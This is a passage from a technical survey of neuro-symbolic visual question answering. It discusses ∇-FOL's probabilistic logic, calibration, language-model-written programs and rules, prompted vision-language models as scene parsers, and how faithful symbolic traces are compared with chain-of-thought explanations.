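| a and b | a × b |
| not a | 1 − a |
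| for every object | the product of all the objects' values |
| there is an object | 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… |

Suppose the question is "Is there a chair to the left of everything else?" and the photograph contains a chair, a table and a lamp. The oracle gives these objects probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being a chair. It gives the chair a probability of 0.9 of being left of the table and 0.8 of being left of the lamp, so the chair's probability of being left of both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the table's probability of being left of everything else is 0.07 and the lamp's is 0.06, multiplying by the chair probabilities gives 0.648, 0.014 and 0.006. The probability of "yes", meaning that at least one object meets both conditions, is then 1 − 0.352 × 0.986 × 0.994 = 0.66. For an open question such as "What color is the chair?", the system tests a formula for each plausible colour and picks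 the most probable colour.

These rules can give different answers from NS-CL's. In the earlier example, where three objects each had a one-third probability of being red, NS-CL answered no when asked whether there was a red object. ∇-FOL calculates 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70 and answers yes. But its formula treats the objects as independent, so small errors add up. A hundred objects, each with a 2% probability of being red, would give 0.87.

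This arithmetic has no trainable parameters, so one can replace the oracle without changing the reasoning. Amizadeh and colleagues first tested the reasoning with ground-truth scene graphs and programs, and 96% of the answers to GQA's validation questions were right. They inspected the rest and found that almost all involved errors in the scene graphs or programs. This confirms that the logic can handle GQA's questions. But software generated those questions, so the result doesn't show that the logic could handle questions people write.

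They then trained an oracle from answers, using object features from Faster-RCNN, a standard detector. With correct programs, accuracy on a separate test set was 51.9% overall, with 42.7% on open questions and 65.1% on questions with two possible answers. Most of the drop from 96% must come from vision, because the logic and the source of the programs were the same.

Amizadeh and colleagues conclude that the features contain enough information to answer 51.9% of the questions. This figure is probably too high, because guessing gets half of the two-answer questions right. A system that knew the answers to 30% of these and guessed the rest would also score 65%. But a wrong answer doesn't prove the information was missing, since a better oracle might have found it in the same features.

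The oracle learned "wooden" from answers to questions, as NS-CL learned "red". Its concepts remain largely untested because its score measures only the accuracy of the resulting answers.

### Compensating for what the system cannot see

The questions that the trained oracle got wrong, even with correct programs, form a "hard" set, and the others an "easy" one. Amizadeh and colleagues used these sets to compare MAC with LXMERT, a network pretrained on large numbers of images and texts. Both received the same object features as ∇-FOL. In this comparison ∇-FOL had to translate the questions itself. The figures are in per cent:

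| System | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, hard questions | Errors on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 55.4 | 30.5 | 23.7 |
| LXMERT | 61.1 | 38.4 | 17.9 |
| ∇-FOL | 51.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| ∇-FOL with calibration | 54.8 | 12.9 | 6.3 |

Translating the questions lowered ∇-FOL's score by less than half a point, so language was hardly an obstacle on GQA. ∇-FOL scored 1.8% on hard questions, presumably because some faulty programs happened to give the right answer where the correct program had failed.

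The paper treats accuracy on hard questions as a measure of reasoning, which it defines as the ability to answer despite imperfect perception. If a question mentions a "broken wooden chair" and there is only one chair, a model can ignore "broken" and still find the right object. That is sensible, but it resembles the shortcuts that CLEVR's designers wanted to expose with effective questions. Under this definition, a good guess from the wording also counts as reasoning. On hard questions with two possible answers, MAC scored 58.8% and LXMERT 63.0%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Their scores on open hard questions, 18.1% and 25.3%, are better evidence of reasoning.

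Calibration gives ∇-FOL some of the same ability. After each step, a small network that has read the program's concept words adjusts the probability α:

C(α) = cα^a / (cα^a + d(1 − c)(1 − α)^b)

With a = b = d = 1 and c = 0.5, the probabilities stay the same. If c rises to 0.8, a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.63, but 0.01 only becomes 0.04. The system can therefore accept weak evidence that a chair is broken when the question mentions a broken chair, but it still needs some evidence.

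All of the gain came from two-answer questions, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 72.0%, while accuracy on open questions stayed at 41.2%. But Amizadeh and colleagues point out that errors on easy questions more than doubled, and that answers to logically related questions agreed less often.

Calibration also changes what a person can learn from the trace. In the 2018 system, the object table was the same for every question. After calibration, the value for "broken" depends partly on the other words in the question, so the same chair can count as broken for one question and intact for another. A reader therefore can't treat the value as a judgement about the chair alone.

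### When language models write the programs

Two 2023 systems, VisProg and ViperGPT, use pretrained models for both perception and reasoning. A language model writes a program for each question, and the program calls pretrained vision models. For "Is the mug on the table chipped?", the program might find the mug and then use a vision model to check whether it is chipped. Nobody has to list "chipped" as a concept beforehand, and the system doesn't train an embedding for it, so the concept's meaning depends on how the vision model handles the word.

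Both systems can also pass a whole question to a pretrained VQA model as a single step. The trace then shows only the question and the answer, much like an end-to-end network. How much of the reasoning a program shows therefore depends on how finely the language model divides the task.

LEFT, from *What's Left?* (2023), relies less on pretrained models. A language model translates the question into a logical program, but the system still trains its own concepts. Mao and colleagues describe the general method, in which the system creates a representation for each new concept word that appears in a program and learns it from data. This removes the fixed word list, but the system still learns the meanings by training on a particular task, so the risk of reasoning shortcuts remains.

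*Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* takes its GQA rules from a system that uses two pretrained models, CLIP and OWL-ViT, without further training. The system extracts from the photograph only the facts that the question needs. This is practical because a full description of a street scene would be enormous, but it gives up the 2018 design's advantage of describing a scene once, before anyone asks about it.

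### Pretrained models as scene parsers

A simpler option is to keep a program that people have specified and ask a general-purpose model to describe the objects. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, call this neuro-symbolic prompting. The intermediate concept is a word that the model writes, such as "metal". They compared this design with Scallop, a framework that trains networks from answers through a logic program. The results on CLEVR, in per cent, were:

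| Source of the object descriptions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scallop, trained on the task | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 90.0 |
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion | 16.0 |
| InternVL2.5, 38 billion | 73.0 |
| InternVL2.5, 78 billion | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5 |

Larger models did much better, and Stein and colleagues argue that training specialised vision networks is becoming less worthwhile. But Scallop is a weak baseline on CLEVR. Even the best prompted model made about nine times as many errors as NS-CL had in 2019, although it needed only two worked examples in its prompt.

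Stein and colleagues also checked the symbols against CLEVR's labels, but only for questions that Scallop answered correctly and prompted Gemini did not. Scallop had the true symbols in 14% of these cases. They conclude that Scallop's advantage came mostly from wrong symbols that led to the right answer.

This conclusion is stronger than the check supports. In one of their examples, Scallop labeled a large blue sphere as small, but the program never used the sphere's size, so the error didn't affect the answer. They also selected cases that Gemini got wrong and report no matching figure for the questions that only Gemini got right. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of how often Scallop's concepts are wrong in general.

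Stein and colleagues' test on photographs of leaves is more revealing. The program identifies the species from the leaf's margin, shape and texture, using a decision tree from a plant database. Scallop identified 81.1% of the leaves correctly, compared with 50.9% for GPT-4o and 40.5% for Gemini. The dataset has no labels for the three properties, so Stein and colleagues asked ten people to judge Scallop's descriptions of leaves that Scallop had classified correctly and Gemini had not. The raters rejected 58.8% of the margin descriptions and 60.0% of the shape descriptions. Their agreement with one another on texture was barely above chance.

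Scallop's training rewards any description that leads the decision tree to the right species. If a leaf of an "elliptical" species is folded and looks oblong, Scallop learns to label it elliptical, while Gemini labels it oblong and gets the species wrong. Scallop's word then reflects which branch of the tree to take more than what the leaf looks like. This can happen even when the data allows only one meaning for each word, because the tree's descriptions of species don't always match the photographs. The study is small, with 15 leaves per property, and rejecting Scallop's word doesn't prove that Gemini's was right.

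A prompted model is not subject to this pressure because it is not trained on the program's answers. Slight noise in the leaf photographs also lowered its accuracy less, by about 6 points compared with 11 for the trained system.

### Language models as authors of rules

A language model can also write the rules that define the operations. The *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules* paper, from June 2026, starts with a complete set of rules for a dataset, deletes every rule that mentions one operation, and asks a language model to replace them. The model sees up to ten examples, each with a scene, a question and the expected answer. A solver runs each proposed rule, and if the rule has a syntax error or gives the wrong answer, the model can try to correct it. A new rule must also preserve the answers to earlier examples.

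Deleting the rules for `select`, which finds objects of a given class, reduced accuracy on GQA to 9.6%. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote replacement rules that restored accuracy to 100%, but LLaMA 3's rules raised it to only 32.2%. On CLEVR, Gemini 3 Pro restored all nine tested operations perfectly. The models might have seen similar rules in their training data, so it helps that a further experiment tested operations that GQA lacks. GPT-4o wrote perfect rules for three of these, including counting the objects of a class, and scored about 97% on a fourth, which checks whether one object is between two others.

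All of these tests used correct descriptions of the scenes and questions. The concepts were words from the datasets' labels, so near-perfect scores on GQA are not evidence that any system can recognize what is in the photographs.

The choice of test scenes also affects what the rules mean. For example, CLEVR's `unique` has a constraint that keeps it from passing two objects on. When scenes are correct and questions are unambiguous, there is never a second object, so a version without the constraint would score just as well. The paper's method for simplifying rules removes any new rule that doesn't change the answers on a sample, so it would remove this constraint. The loss would matter only when a real scene parser reported two matching objects, because the program would no longer detect the problem.

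### When a pretrained model judges the concepts

Pretrained models can also choose the concepts. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way for image classification, without questions. A vision-language model lists what appears in training images, and GPT-4o-mini turns the list into rules with up to three conditions, such as visible rows of crops for farmland. For a new image, a vision-language model answers whether each condition holds, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the concept's value. A rule's score is the lowest value among its conditions, as in NS-CL's filters.

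The comparison system, Symbol-LLM, generates its conditions from the class names alone. With a model called InstructBLIP making the visual judgements, Concept-RuleNet correctly classified 57.3% of one set of satellite images, compared with 48.0% for Symbol-LLM and 41.3% for InstructBLIP alone. On blood cells the figures were 18.1%, 13.6% and 11.6%. With eight cell types to choose from, the best result is only slightly above guessing.

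Sinha and colleagues wanted concepts that are actually present in the images, but they checked this with InstructBLIP, one of the models they also used to detect the concepts. If it wrongly detects something in an image, it can make the same mistake in the check. One of Symbol-LLM's conditions for dense housing was a high demand for housing, which no satellite image can show directly, yet the visual model gave it a high probability of being present. A "yes" from such a model may only mean that the phrase fits the picture. Human labels for a few hundred images would have been a better test.

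The explanation can also differ from the reason for the answer. The final score for a class is

(1 − λ) × direct prediction + λ × rule score

where λ was 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the dataset. Suppose λ is 0.5, the direct prediction favours farmland by 0.9 to 0.1, and the rules favour housing by 0.8 to 0.3. Farmland wins by 0.60 to 0.45, although the rules pointed to housing. The module networks of 2015 had the same problem when they combined their modules with a guess from the question. Removing the direct prediction would make the rules a faithful explanation, but perhaps at some cost: on the satellite images, accuracy fell from 57.3% to 48.0% when λ rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

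### What pretrained concepts gain and lose

Training only on same-colour questions leaves 40,320 ways to name CLEVR's colours. A pretrained model has learned from many images and captions which things people call red, so it is very unlikely to swap "red" and "green" throughout. It also never trains on CoGenT's split A, so it can't pick up the colour rule for cubes from that split. For common words, this is an advantage over learning concepts from a narrow set of answers.

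Pretraining on broad data doesn't guarantee that a model learns the meaning a task needs. A folded leaf may not appear to meet the plant database's definition of "elliptical". In CLEVR, "large" refers to an object's real size, so a model has to account for the object's distance. Pretraining can also introduce confounders. If most bananas in the training photographs are yellow, a model may use colour to recognise them, and the person who writes the prompt usually can't inspect those photographs to check.

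Testing also becomes harder. CLEVR's labels cover all of NS-CL's object concepts, but no set of labels covers an open vocabulary. The networks behind NS-CL's words are also small enough for a laboratory to retrain, while the best prompted system on CLEVR relies on a model with 72 billion parameters to identify "rubber". The word is just as readable in that system's trace, but working out how the model got it from the image is a much larger task.

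Some of these models also run on a company's servers and can change without a change of name. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules* gives this as a reason its experiments may not repeat exactly. A check of "rubber" in a hosted model may therefore be valid only for the version tested, whereas a trained concept stays the same until someone retrains it.

### Compared with a model that simply answers

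A vision-language model can also write out its reasoning and then answer the question itself, which is known as chain-of-thought. Stein and colleagues compared this with having the model only describe the objects while a program did the reasoning. On CLEVR with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using a program gave higher accuracy, which was also more stable as questions required longer programs.

The comparison favours the program because people specified the symbolic part in advance. When ChatGPT had to write its own code for a CLEVR question, it got the code wrong, and Stein and colleagues suggest that this can be worse than answering directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also old by late 2026, so its results are poor evidence of the size of the gap today. Vellamcheti and colleagues found that newer models differ widely in how consistent their spatial answers are, so a fixed program may help some far more than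 others.

For interpretability, the more important comparison is between a list of symbols and a chain-of-thought as explanations. Stein and colleagues describe a case in which the prompted system was asked what a green cylinder was made of and wrongly answered "rubber". The list of symbols showed that it had mistaken the metal cylinder for a rubber one. They argue that a chain-of-thought would be harder to debug, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

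The argument is sound for the reasoning steps, though they didn't test it by experiment. If someone changes "rubber" to "metal" in the list and runs the program again, the answer has to change, but after the same edit to a model's written reasoning, the model may either follow the new text or repeat its old answer. An experiment could measure how often each happens, using the same questions and the same model to supply the object descriptions.

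However, written reasoning can include information that the trace leaves out. A model might write that the cylinder looks matte and is therefore probably rubber, while the trace contains only the word "rubber". The explanation is useful if the surface influenced the judgement, but it could also be a plausible reason the model produced afterwards, which would be misleading. One could test this by rendering the same cylinder with a shinier surface and checking whether both the description and the answer change.
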